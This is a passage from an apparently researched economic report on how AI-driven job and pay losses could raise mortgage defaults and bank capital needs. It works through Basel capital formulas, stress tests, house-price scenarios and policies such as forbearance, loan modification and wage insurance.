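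Estimates for Australia are cruder. In March 2026, analysts at the bank Macquarie estimated that about 10% of Australian mortgage payments were exposed to AI. Martin (2026), in *Mortgage belt suburbs most exposed to AI job risk*, reports that the property company FoundIt has flagged hundreds of suburbs where job cuts and stalled wages could coincide with high mortgage debt. A suburb's mix of jobs is weak evidence of which residents have large mortgages. Australian banks keep most home loans on their own books, so they would bear most of any losses.

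### The formula behind bank capital

International rules written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision let large banks calculate capital from their own estimates of the probability of default (PD). Big French banks do this for most of their mortgages. The formula comes from a model by the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, in which the state of a borrower's finances depends on the economy and on personal luck:

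X = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × e

Z represents the state of the economy, which affects all borrowers, and e represents one borrower's luck. Both are random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two borrowers' finances. A large lender's losses average out when ρ is 0, but when it is 1, borrowers all default together or not at all.

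A borrower defaults when X falls below a threshold. Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation, so the threshold is Φ⁻¹(PD). For a PD of 0.5% it is −2.58. Once the state of the economy is known, the share of borrowers who default is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × Z) / √(1 − ρ))

The rules ask for enough capital to survive an economy so bad that a worse one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. That means setting Z to −3.09, or minus Φ⁻¹(0.999), which gives

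stressed default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ))

Required capital, as a share of the loan balance, is LGD × (stressed default rate − PD). The rules subtract PD because a bank should already cover expected losses from interest. They set ρ at 0.15 for every mortgage, regardless of the borrower's occupation.

For a pool of mortgages with a PD of 0.5%, the numerator is −2.58 + 0.387 × 3.09, or −1.38, and dividing by 0.922 gives −1.50. The stressed default rate is Φ(−1.50), about 6.7%. If the bank loses 20% of the balance on each default, it needs capital of 0.2 × (6.7% − 0.5%), or about 1.2% of balances.

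### Adding a technology shock

Suppose 40% of the pool's borrowers work in exposed occupations, 15% of those borrowers lose their jobs, and 20% of those who lose their jobs default. These defaults add 1.2 percentage points to PD (40% × 15% × 20%), raising it to 1.7%. The stressed default rate rises to 15.8% and required capital to 2.8%. The bank would need about $11,300 of capital for the example household's $400,000 mortgage, instead of $5,000.

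Assuming a fifth is severe, since the estimates in section five imply an increase of seven to twelve percentage points. This example also puts all of the 15% displacement into one year, while the Sharp illustration spreads it over two.

| | PD | Stressed default rate | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology shock | 0.5% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| 40% exposed, 7% of the displaced default | 0.9% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
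| 10% exposed, a fifth of the displaced default | 0.8% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| 40% exposed, a fifth of the displaced default | 1.7% | 15.8% | 2.8% |

The shock alone would not exhaust even the bank's original capital. With a default probability of 1.7% and a 20% loss on defaulted balances, the bank would lose 0.34% of balances in the year, and it holds capital equal to 1.2%. But it would enter the next recession with much less protection than its old default probability implied. If regulators then made it rebuild its capital, it might do so by lending less.

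The formula also explains part of Hurlin and Pérignon's result, because required capital rises much faster with PD when PD is very low than when it is already high. The table below applies the same kind of shock to a very safe class of loans and a risky one, assuming a 20% LGD.

| | Safe class | Risky class, equally exposed | Risky class, half as exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD before | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
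| PD after | 1.3% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Capital before | 0.4% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Capital after | 2.4% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Increase (percentage points) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the two classes are equally exposed, the safe class needs more than three times as much extra capital as the risky one. If the risky class is half as exposed, the multiple is just over six. These classes are invented and don't reconstruct the French test, but they suggest that its sixfold gap doesn't depend on extreme assumptions.

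Most American banks follow a simpler rule, which requires capital of at least 4% of the balance on an ordinary first mortgage, whatever the borrower's PD. That is more than the formula requires even after the shock. The rule is blunt, but it means a bank can't underestimate the capital it needs by relying on borrowers' past records.

### Would ρ rise too?

The calculation so far changes PD but keeps ρ at 0.15. Regulators chose that value more than twenty years ago, with a bad economy in mind as the shared risk. A technology shock adds a second shared risk for some borrowers. Doubling ρ to 0.30 would raise the original pool's required capital from 1.2% to 2.8%, as much as the increase in PD did.

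How much ρ rises depends on the share of borrowers in the pool who are exposed. Suppose the technology adds 0.15 to the correlation between two exposed borrowers and nothing to any other pair. If 40% of borrowers are exposed, both borrowers are exposed in only 16% of pairs (0.4 × 0.4), so the average correlation rises by 0.024. If every borrower is exposed, it rises by 0.15, which doubles it.

| | Average ρ | Capital if ρ stays at 0.15 | Capital with the new ρ |
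|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of borrowers exposed | 0.17 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| All borrowers exposed | 0.30 | 4.3% | 8.2% |

A national lender would see little change in ρ, the correlation between borrowers, while a bank that lends mainly to software engineers in one city could need almost twice the capital that the formula specifies. For credit cards, the rules set ρ at just 0.04, on the assumption that most people miss payments for reasons unrelated to other borrowers. That assumption is the most likely to fail if thousands of professionals lose similar jobs and then use up their card limits.

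Banks might also gain from AI through their business loans. In *Headwind or tailwind?*, Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026) studied euro-area banks' own estimates of the probability that private firms will default. After ChatGPT's release, banks lowered these estimates by about 5% for firms in highly exposed industries, but by less for firms that employ many people relative to their size. A company that replaces its accountants with AI may become a safer borrower while the accountants become riskier ones. A bank that lends to both is partly hedged, unlike a specialist mortgage lender.

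### A test on real American loans

Anderson and Kogler, writing for the mortgage analytics company RiskSpan, ran a stress test on about 500,000 actual non-qualified mortgages (loans outside the federal standard for safe lending). In April 2026, these loans were worth $196 billion and backed 810 securities.

Lenders' records of borrowers' occupations were too incomplete to rely on, so the test uses each home's location instead. Anderson and Kogler started with the national rise in unemployment and fall in house prices from the 2008 crisis. They then shifted more of both to metropolitan areas with more AI-exposed jobs, using exposure scores from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation. Washington, Boston, San Francisco and Seattle, which had only moderate losses after 2008, become the worst hit in the test.

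Over the life of the loans, projected defaults rise from 3.6% to 7.4% of the total and losses from 0.5% to 2.2%. Losses grow faster because falling prices reduce what lenders recover in foreclosure. The implied loss given default, which is losses divided by defaults, is about 14% before the shock and 30% after it.

| Loan-to-value ratio | Defaults without the shock | Defaults with it |
|---|---|---|
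| 40% or less | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Above 80% | 6.0% | 12.6% |

Defaults roughly double at every level of equity, but the total loss stays moderate because less than 5% of the loan balance has a loan-to-value ratio above 80% and about half is below 60%. Defaults rise by more than eight percentage points in the most exposed metropolitan areas and by 2.6 points in Riverside, California, although this difference follows directly from how the test distributes the shock.

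Anderson and Kogler also assumed the size of the shock. They chose a crisis as large as 2008 because nobody can forecast displacement well, so their results don't show how likely such losses are. RiskSpan also sells the kind of analysis that the test recommends. Still, the test gives a useful estimate of the losses from a 2008-sized shock aimed at the most exposed cities. Investors in these loans would lose about $4.3 billion, or 2.2% of the $196 billion outstanding. These loans make up only 1.5% of American mortgage debt.

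### Who pays when an American mortgage fails

The owner's equity absorbs the first loss on any mortgage. Who bears any further loss depends on who guarantees or holds the loan. The shares below are approximate.

| Type of loan | Share of mortgage debt | Who bears losses beyond the owner's equity |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | About half | Private mortgage insurers on small down payments, then investors who have agreed to share losses, then the two companies, then the Treasury |
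| Insured or guaranteed by the FHA or the Department of Veterans Affairs | About a fifth | Mainly the federal government |
| Held by banks and credit unions | About a quarter | The lender |
| In securities without a government-backed guarantee | A few percent | Investors |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac normally require private mortgage insurance when a borrower puts down less than 20%. With 10% down on a $500,000 home, the loan is $450,000, and the insurer typically covers losses up to a quarter of that, or $112,500. If a foreclosure after a 20% fall in prices recovers $295,000, as in section one, the loss is $155,000. The insurer pays $112,500, and Fannie Mae and its investors lose the remaining $42,500. The example household put 20% down and has no such insurance, so its foreclosure would cost Fannie Mae and its investors the full $105,000.

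A careful borrower with a good salary can therefore leave the guarantor with a larger loss than a financially stretched borrower would. The insurer must also be able to pay its claims. Several mortgage insurers stopped selling new policies after 2008, and some paid only part of what they owed policyholders.

Suppose all the roughly $6.8 trillion of mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee resembled the pool above, with 40% of borrowers exposed.

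| | Loss without displacement | Loss with displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $7 billion | $23 billion |
| 1-in-1,000 year | $92 billion | $215 billion |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a combined net worth of more than $170 billion in late 2025. They could absorb the technology shock several times over in an ordinary year, but not if it arrived with an economic collapse. The Treasury put about $190 billion into them after 2008. Actual losses would likely be smaller than estimated here, because the estimates ignore private insurance and loss-sharing investors. The assumed loss given default of 20% is also probably too high for owners who have built up a lot of equity.

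Mortgage servicers could run short of cash before anyone recorded a loss. When a borrower stops paying, the servicer usually has to keep sending money to the investors for some months and gets it back later. Many of the largest servicers are not banks, so they have no deposits to draw on and need credit lines from banks, which might be cutting back on lending at the same time.

Banks hold a disproportionate share of the mortgages that highly paid professionals take out. In 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy loans above $832,750 in most of the country, or above about $1.25 million in the most expensive areas. Banks usually keep these larger loans, called jumbo mortgages. A fall in office salaries in San Francisco would therefore affect bank balance sheets more directly than a fall in warehouse pay.

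American banks hold about $2.7 trillion of home mortgages and would lose about $85 billion on them at the pool's worst-year loss rate. For credit cards, with a PD of 7% and a ρ of 0.04, the formula gives a stressed default rate of 19%. At an 85% LGD, lenders would lose about $210 billion on the country's $1.285 trillion of card debt, before any effect of AI. Together, the two losses equal about 12% of the banking system's roughly $2.5 trillion of equity.

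The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test supports the view that big banks could cope. It assumed 10% unemployment and a 33% fall in house prices. In that scenario, the 22 banks tested would together lose more than $550 billion, and their capital, by the main measure, would fall from 13.4% to 11.6% of risk-weighted assets, still far above the legal minimum.

The recession in a stress test ends after a few years, and people get their jobs back. A bank that modified a programmer's mortgage expecting a recovery could face a second default if the old salary didn't return. Hurlin and Pérignon argue in an op-ed, described in HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*, that conventional tests underestimate credit risk from AI because high earners look safe in them.

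### How far could house prices fall?

Local downturns give some idea of the range.

| Place and period | Fall in house prices | Main local cause |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, Oklahoma City and Calgary, mid-2010s | 5% to 15% | Collapse in oil prices |
| Los Angeles, 1990–96 | About a quarter | Recession and cuts in defence spending |
| Austin, from its peak to autumn 2026 | 23.4% | End of the pandemic housing boom |

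The first range comes from Anderson and Kogler. Los Angeles is the closest parallel, because many aerospace engineers there lost well-paid jobs in an industry that never regained its old size. Home prices took about six years to reach the bottom, so an owner who recognised early in the decline that the jobs weren't coming back could have sold without much loss.

Forced sales can make a price fall worse. In a city with 100,000 owner-occupied homes, about 4,700 change hands in a normal year. If 40% of owners work in exposed occupations and 15% of those are displaced, 6,000 households lose their old pay. If a third of them sell within a year, they add 2,000 homes to the market, more than 40% of a normal year's sales, just as other exposed workers are putting off buying. John Campbell, Stefano Giglio and Parag Pathak found in *Forced Sales and House Prices* (2011) that foreclosed homes in Massachusetts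 sold for 27% less than similar homes, and that each foreclosure lowered the prices of homes within about 80 metres by roughly 1%.

Lenders lose much more when defaults and LGD rise together. The example mortgage in section one had an LGD of 5% at current prices and 26% after a 20% fall. If the PD also rises from 0.5% to 1.7%, the expected annual loss goes from 0.025% of the balance to 0.44%, nearly eighteen times as much. The rise in LGD contributes more to that increase than the rise in defaults.

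A gradual squeeze on pay would do much less damage. After ten years of the Slow illustration, lenders that cap payments at a fixed share of income would lend exposed workers 10% less, and house prices in their neighbourhoods might be about 10% lower than otherwise. But 2.5% inflation would have raised general prices by 28% over the decade, so homes would probably still sell for more dollars than their owners had paid, and mortgage balances don't rise with inflation.

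### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of a prime mortgage crisis is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from June 2028 that the investment newsletter Citrini Research published in February 2026. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI, those workers have cut their spending, and companies with weaker sales have bought more AI to save money.

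The borrowers in trouble have credit scores of around 780 and put 20% down. At first they keep paying their mortgages by drawing on home equity lines, retirement accounts and credit cards, so delinquency figures look healthy for some time. House prices are already falling in San Francisco, Seattle and Austin. According to the memo, these loans, unlike the subprime loans of 2006, were good when banks made them, but the borrowers' earning power changed afterwards.

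Its description of how people borrow fits the evidence in section four fairly well, but its macroeconomics is more doubtful. Suppose each dollar of lost pay leads to spending cuts that cost other workers m dollars of pay. The total loss is then 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m) dollars. A lost dollar becomes $1.43 if m is 0.3 and $2.50 if m is 0.6. Losses grow without limit only if m is 1 or more. That is hard to reach through spending alone, because people usually cut their spending by less than the pay they lose, and part of what they cut would have gone to profits, taxes or imports.

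The scenario gets around this with its second loop, in which weak sales lead companies to automate faster. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models a similar displacement spiral mathematically. The spiral's course depends on how fast AI improves, how quickly companies adopt it and how quickly new work for people appears. Chen has since replaced the paper with a different one, so the model is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a crisis.

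Critics mostly disputed those speeds. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that demand for software engineers was rising, that adoption at work was growing steadily, and that the cost of computing power would slow companies down. It also argued that higher productivity normally lowers prices and raises real incomes. Money that a company saves on wages goes to its customers or its owners, who can spend it. The scenario holds only if they spend much less of it than the workers would have, and if governments and central banks respond weakly.

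Events since February have not settled the argument. Unemployment was only 4.1% in the third quarter, so there is no sign of a spiral, but AI has improved very quickly and white-collar employment is shrinking. Ten percent unemployment would be no worse than the Federal Reserve assumed in its 2025 bank stress test. The scenario is more worrying than that test mainly because nobody in it regains their old salary.

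### If the AI boom fails instead

Many warnings about AI and finance concern the opposite danger, that companies have spent too much on data centres and won't earn enough to repay investors. Both dangers could hurt homeowners, but this one would start with investors' losses rather than a fall in borrowers' incomes.

| | AI lowers pay | AI investment disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| First losses | Salaries in exposed occupations | Share prices and AI companies' bonds |
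| Households hit first | Office workers, including those with no shares | Shareholders, technology staff and construction workers |
| Lenders hit first | Card issuers, mortgage guarantors and banks with jumbo loans | Bondholders and private credit funds |
| Would the lost jobs return? | Perhaps not in the same occupation | Some would, once investment recovered |

In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, argues that investors could lose a lot of money in an investment bust without causing a crisis like 2008. The firms that held risky mortgage securities before that crisis had borrowed 30 or more dollars for each dollar of their own, much of it overnight. Large private credit funds today have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity. Household debt has fallen from 98% of GDP at its 2008 peak to 66%, and payments on that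 debt have fallen from 16% of income to 11%.

Lower household debt would help in either kind of trouble, since people who owe less can absorb a larger pay cut. Furman's main argument is that lenders are already nervous and charge accordingly, whereas the danger in 2006 lay in securities that almost everyone considered safe. That argument applies less well here. Bonds from CoreWeave, an AI company, yielded about 15% in November 2026, but lenders don't charge an accountant with a 780 credit score extra for the risk of AI. By Furman's test, a prime mortgage is therefore a more worrying asset than an AI company's bond.

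The way Americans finance mortgages is much safer than it used to be. Investors fund most mortgages by buying long-term securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the government. If defaults rose, investors would still be paid and would have little reason to rush to sell. The guarantors would absorb the losses gradually.

An investment bust would reach housing mainly through wealthy buyers. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* that the Nasdaq share index fell 18% between October 6 and November 20, 2026, and that the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%. About 62% of American adults own shares, but the richest tenth of households own 88% of them by value. An estate agent cited by Carbonaro expects the damage to be concentrated in luxury markets such as San Francisco and Miami. Furman finds that households didn't raise their spending much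 as the market rose, so he doesn't expect them to cut it drastically if the market falls.

Estimates of banks' exposure to a bust vary with what they include. The Chicago Fed puts the average bank's lending to industries close to AI at about 0.8% of its assets. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports a much larger figure for the biggest banks, but it also counts large technology firms, utilities and private credit vehicles. In a European Central Bank exercise on private credit losses, described in Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says* (2026), banks lost no more than 1.3% of their equity, and insurers lost the most in money terms.

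An investment bust could also lead to job losses from automation. If the bust caused a recession, companies might automate faster, as American firms have done in past downturns (section two). Office workers could then lose their jobs after the companies that built the technology had lost their value.

### Central banks' latest assessments

The Federal Reserve considers American households to be in good shape. According to its November 2026 stability report, summarised in 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*, household debt relative to GDP is below its historical median and most homeowners have substantial equity, though late payments on car loans are well above their median. House prices remain high relative to rents, so they could fall.

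AI is now the risk that the Federal Reserve's market contacts mention most. Nearly nine in ten cited it in the autumn survey, up from half in the spring (Kingsley 2026, *Mounting risks of AI boom dominate Fed's financial stability report*). Their autumn worries included high share prices, complex financing and AI-driven cyberattacks. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* records that some of the 20 contacts surveyed in the spring also named risks to the labour market. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that he was less worried about direct losses, because debt still finances a limited part of the boom. He was more concerned that a sharp fall in AI-related assets could force indebted funds to sell.

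British households are less able to absorb a loss of income. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, finds them resilient overall but warns that higher interest rates and costs are reducing some families' spare income. Its warnings about AI concern debt-funded investment and the growing links between financial firms. British mortgage rates are usually fixed for only two to five years, so a professional whose pay fell in 2027 might have to refinance at a higher rate in the same year. An American with a thirty-year fixed rate wouldn't have to.

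The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is also considering the possibility of a bust. In June it compared the AI boom to the nineteenth-century railway and canal manias, according to *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns* (Crosman, 2026).

The European Central Bank comes closer to addressing the risk that wages fall. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) for November includes a special feature on AI adoption in finance and the wider economy, and separately warns that weaker demand for labour and higher energy costs may challenge vulnerable households. It judges that banks are well placed to absorb shocks. Vulnerable households would probably miss payments first, but in Hurlin and Pérignon's test required capital rises most for the least vulnerable households.

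## Which policies would protect borrowers and lenders from a lasting fall in earnings?

Most of the help available to American borrowers in late 2026 would help them through a temporary loss of pay, and very little would cover part of a permanent one. Unemployment benefits and pauses in loan payments help a household pay its bills until its income recovers. Loss-sharing permanently moves part of the cost to a lender or taxpayers. Income-contingent student loans do this automatically, and bankruptcy does it once a borrower cannot repay.

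Since May 2026, Freddie Mac has required mortgage servicers to classify a borrower's hardship as temporary or permanent, according to Orrick's *Freddie Mac issues bulletin updating servicing policies* (2026). A divorce is easy to classify, but a layoff is hard because a programmer who has just lost a job doesn't know whether the old salary will come back. The workers in section four tended to be too hopeful. A policy is therefore more useful if it doesn't require anyone to forecast the borrower's pay.

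After a 30% pay cut, the example household is about $830 short each month and has lost about $507,000 of future earnings in present value. None of the policies below replaces much of the $507,000, but some could close the monthly gap.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a laid-off worker's wages for a limited time. Employers fund regular benefits through payroll taxes, and the federal government usually pays for most of the extra weeks in a deep recession. In section five's example, benefits make the household's savings last nearly five months instead of about three.

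Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2018), in *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer*, estimated that federal extensions of unemployment benefits after 2008 prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures. They compared laid-off homeowners across states and years with more or less generous benefits. They also estimated that raising a state's maximum total benefit by $3,600 prevents 13% of the rise in mortgage delinquency that layoffs cause. The extensions prevented two thirds more foreclosures than the government's two main mortgage relief programmes combined, according to the American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018).

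Those figures are probably too high. Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, points out that many states set their maximum benefit as a percentage of the average local wage. Benefits therefore rise when a state's economy improves, which is also when laid-off people are less likely to miss mortgage payments anyway. Accounting for this shrinks the estimated effect of regular benefits by nearly 65% and that of the federal extensions by over 40%, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The $3,600 would then prevent about 5% of the rise in delinquency instead of 13%. *UI Benefit Expansions and Local Financial Distress* notes that the 1.3 million figure also multiplies an effect on individuals by the total extension, ignoring any effects on the wider economy.

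Benefits should still help homeowners, and Kessler's result doesn't show otherwise. As section five showed, most defaulters had lost nearly a whole mortgage payment's worth of monthly income, and benefits would replace some of it. We don't yet know how many foreclosures a given amount of money prevents.

Generous unemployment benefits also change how much people borrow before any layoff. In *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance* (2014), an earlier version of their work, Hsu, Matsa and Melzer found that where benefits were more generous, lenders offered more credit at lower rates to low-income households at risk of layoff. Arslan, Degerli and colleagues argue that generous benefits lead households to save less and take on bigger mortgages, and banks to hold more of those loans. In their model, the extra debt can outweigh the stabilising effect of the benefits and deepen a recession.

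Unemployment benefits stop when the worker takes a new job, even one that pays 30% less. They would not help anyone in the Slow illustration, where nobody is laid off.

### Forbearance

Forbearance lets a borrower skip payments for a time while still owing them. In March 2020 Congress gave anyone with a federally backed mortgage and a pandemic-related hardship the right to pause payments for up to a year, and agencies later extended this to 18 months for many borrowers. By June 2020 servicers had paused about 8.5% of mortgages. Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19*, found that borrowers with more than $2 trillion in mortgages, student loans, car loans and credit card debt had entered forbearance by May 2021. About a third of these borrowers kept paying in full and seem to have treated the pause as a spare credit line.

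Very few of these pauses ended in foreclosure, but conditions were very favorable. Unemployment fell from 14.8% in April 2020 to 3.9% at the end of 2021, and house prices rose so quickly that almost anyone who couldn't resume payments could sell their home. The episode is good evidence that forbearance works when jobs return, but it provides little evidence about job losses that last.

Suppose the example household pauses its mortgage for a year after a permanent 30% pay cut, and the servicer then moves the missed payments to the end of the loan without interest. During the pause, the household skips about $30,300 of payments and has $1,700 a month more than it needs.

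| | Savings when payments resume | Monthly shortfall afterwards | When savings run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbearance | n/a | $830 | After 2 years |
| Forbearance, and the household spends the extra cash | $20,000 | $830 | After 3 years |
| Forbearance, and the household saves the extra cash | $40,400 | $830 | After 5 years |

Forbearance delays the problem by one to three years but leaves the monthly shortfall unchanged. By the end, the household owes about $425,900 instead of $400,000. After selling costs, a fall in the home's price of just over 5% would leave it unable to repay the loan by selling, compared with 11% before the pause. A household that saved the extra cash can make up most of the difference, but one that spent it is less able to clear the debt through a sale than it was before.

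The delay still helps the household, which can use the three extra years to look for a buyer. That may also be enough time to retrain or for children to finish school. The cost to the lender or guarantor is mostly lost interest. If the household sells after seven years, the wait for $30,300 costs about $11,000 at a 6.5% discount rate.

### Lower interest rates

Central banks usually cut interest rates when unemployment rises. This quickly lowers payments on adjustable-rate loans at the expense of savers and bond investors, who earn less. Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen studied American borrowers whose adjustable rates dropped sharply after 2008 and found that halving the payment cut the risk of delinquency by more than half (*Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, 2017).

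More than nine in ten American mortgages have fixed rates, so most owners have to refinance to benefit from lower interest rates. Refinancing requires equity and documented income, and an unemployed borrower lacks the income. The example household could apply once it had a job paying $84,000, but its mortgage rate would have to drop from 6.5% to about 3% to close the $830 gap. In November 2026 market rates were above 7%.

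Unlike most of these tools, refinancing at a lower rate reduces the payment for the life of the loan, whatever happens to the borrower's pay. But a central bank sets rates for the whole economy, and it would have no particular reason to cut them if AI lowered pay in some occupations while unemployment stayed near 4%.

### Changing the loan

A loan modification permanently changes a mortgage's rate, term or balance. After 2008, officials debated whether to reduce borrowers' balances or only their monthly payments. Ganong and Noel (2018), in *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, tested both approaches using quirks in the government's Home Affordable Modification Program.

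To measure the effect of reducing the loan balance, the study compared underwater borrowers who received identical payment cuts for five years. Some also had debt forgiven, averaging $67,000. Forgiveness made no difference to default or spending. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, the government spent $556,000 on forgiveness for each foreclosure it prevented.

Ganong and Noel used an eligibility cutoff to measure how lower payments affect default. Borrowers just below the cutoff could not join the government programme and instead got private modifications, which cut payments by 18 percentage points more, mostly by spreading the loan over more years. The total value of what they owed hardly changed. About 32% of borrowers just above the cutoff defaulted again, compared with about 26% just below it, so a 1% cut in the payment reduced defaults by about 1%. Ganong and Noel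 estimate that restructuring loans this way could have prevented 240,000 more defaults at no extra cost.

The finding about balances applies only to borrowers who still owed more than their home was worth after forgiveness, so they still couldn't sell. A household with a permanent pay cut might benefit much more from forgiveness that let it sell the home and leave without debt. Credit card debt also seems to work differently. In *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress* (2020), Will Dobbie and Jae Song ran a randomised experiment with distressed cardholders. Writing down interest helped them even though the benefit came years later, while lowering minimum payments did not.

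Fannie Mae's current version, the Flex Modification, aims to cut the monthly payment by 20%. The servicer follows a series of steps, stopping when it reaches that target (Fannie Mae 2025). It adds any missed interest to the balance, lowers the interest rate if it is above the market rate, extends the term to as much as 40 years, and then makes up to 30% of the balance interest-free until the borrower sells, refinances or reaches the end of the loan.

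For the example household, the rate would probably stay at 6.5% because market rates are higher. Stretching the loan to 40 years cuts the payment by only 7%, from $2,528 to $2,342. To cut it by 20%, to about $2,020, the servicer also has to make about $54,500 of the balance interest-free.

| | Before | After a Flex Modification |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $2,528 | $2,020 |
| Monthly shortfall on the lower salary | $830 | $320 |
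| How long $20,000 lasts | 2 years | 5 years |
| Still owed when 25 working years end | $129,000 | $287,000 |

The household could close the remaining gap by cutting its living costs by 9%, so this is the first policy so far that could plausibly keep it in the home. The last row shows that the household pays for most of the policy itself, by spreading its debt into retirement, when it may have less income than it does now.

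Fannie Mae bears the rest, since it earns no interest on the $54,500. If the household sold after seven years, the lost interest would cost Fannie Mae about $20,000, the same as the loss on the foreclosure in section one at today's house prices. If prices had fallen 20%, foreclosure would cost $105,000. So a lender with a well-secured loan saves little by modifying it, even though the household may lose its equity in a foreclosure. Lenders gain much more from modification after house prices have fallen, but by then it may be too late for borrowers who could have sold earlier.

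### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new pay. Workers collect it only after they take another job, so it covers a loss that unemployment insurance does not.

The United States has run such a programme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and compared those just old enough to qualify with those just too young. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they adjusted for it by making the same comparison among workers whose applications to the programme the government had refused.

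Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned at least $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers who just missed eligibility, who earned $68,630 on average. Nearly all the gain came from returning to work sooner, and the effect on employment faded to zero after four years. Workers' new wages and the quality of their employers were no worse, although critics had feared that a subsidy would push people into bad jobs. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the programme paid for itself through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits.

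This is the best evidence for any policy in this section, but its scope is narrow. The workers were mostly around 50 and had modest pay. Hyman and colleagues also acknowledge that the study can't show what would happen if the programme covered a much larger share of displaced workers. If thousands of accountants in one city all searched harder for the same jobs, some would get them at the expense of others.

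Wage insurance on these terms would pay the example household $18,000 a year, or about $1,050 a month after tax. That would more than cover the shortfall for two years, but the payments would then stop while the pay cut continued. In present value, they would replace about 7% of the loss. The actual programme would have paid the household nothing, because it excluded people earning more than $50,000 in their new job.

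Extending the payments to the end of a career would cost taxpayers about $254,000 for this household. It would probably not pay for itself, since most of the measured savings came from people finding work sooner. A shorter programme still gives people a reason to take a lower-paid job early, when they have more savings and more choice about whether to sell the house.

Severance pay is a cruder alternative. According to IZA World of Labor, payments based on salary and years of service match workers' losses only on average, so those with the largest pay cuts get too little.

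### Mortgages that adjust to the economy

Lenders could build relief into the loan instead of negotiating it after a default. John Campbell, Nuno Clara and João Cocco (2021), in *Structuring Mortgages for Macroeconomic Stability*, modelled an adjustable-rate mortgage that lets borrowers pay only interest during a recession and repay the principal later. In their model, the option steadied household spending and made borrowers better off, and lenders could offer it cheaply. Adam Guren, Arvind Krishnamurthy and Timothy McQuade (2021), in *Mortgage Design in an Equilibrium Model of the Housing Market*, found that large payment cuts early in a recession prevent more defaults than smaller cuts spread over the life of the loan. A fixed-rate mortgage that the borrower can convert to an adjustable rate performed well in their comparison of designs.

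If rates fell to 4%, an interest-only payment on the example household's mortgage would be $1,333, about $1,200 less than it pays now. That would more than close the gap while the recession lasts. But Campbell and colleagues also found that the option shifts defaults from recessions into better times. This helps the economy, since lenders can absorb losses more easily then, but a household whose salary never recovers would still default later. The contract also provides relief only in a recession, and a gradual fall in accountants' pay might not cause one.

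A loan's terms could instead depend on pay in the borrower's occupation. In *The New Financial Order* (2003), Robert Shiller proposed "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when an index of an occupation's income fell. This avoids the main difficulty with insuring one person's salary, because a worker can't move the index by working less. But a worker's own income can differ widely from the index, as the illustrations in section two show.

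| | Fall in the average pay of exposed workers | Cut in the monthly payment if it follows that average | What a displaced household needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, after ten years | 10% | $253 | Nobody is displaced |
| Sharp, after two years | 4.5% | $114 | $830 |

An index would protect people well in the Slow illustration but badly in Sharp, where it would give a small cut to the 85 households that don't need one and far too small a cut to the 15 that do. Wage insurance would protect people well in Sharp but badly in Slow.

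Lenders also have to be able to absorb the losses from any relief they promise borrowers. Daniel Greenwald, Tim Landvoigt and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financial Fragility with SAM?* (2021) models shared appreciation mortgages, whose payments fall when house prices do, shifting losses from borrowers to lenders. In the model, when every loan followed a national price index, all lenders took losses at once and taxpayers ended up paying for expensive bailouts. Loans that followed local prices made the system safer, because a bank that lost money in one city still received normal payments from others.

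If AI lowered pay only for software engineers in Seattle, a national lender could probably absorb their lower payments. If it lowered office pay everywhere, the lender's losses would be more like those under the national index, and a loan design that protected borrowers would need lenders with more capital.

### More capital and smaller loans

Capital protects a lender whether or not borrowers' earnings recover. International rules allow regulators to add a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets in good times and release it in bad ones. Spain similarly made banks set aside extra provisions during its boom. Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena and colleagues (2017) found that when the crisis came, an extra percentage point of these provisions raised lending to firms by about 9%. The cost falls on bank shareholders, and partly on borrowers through higher rates.

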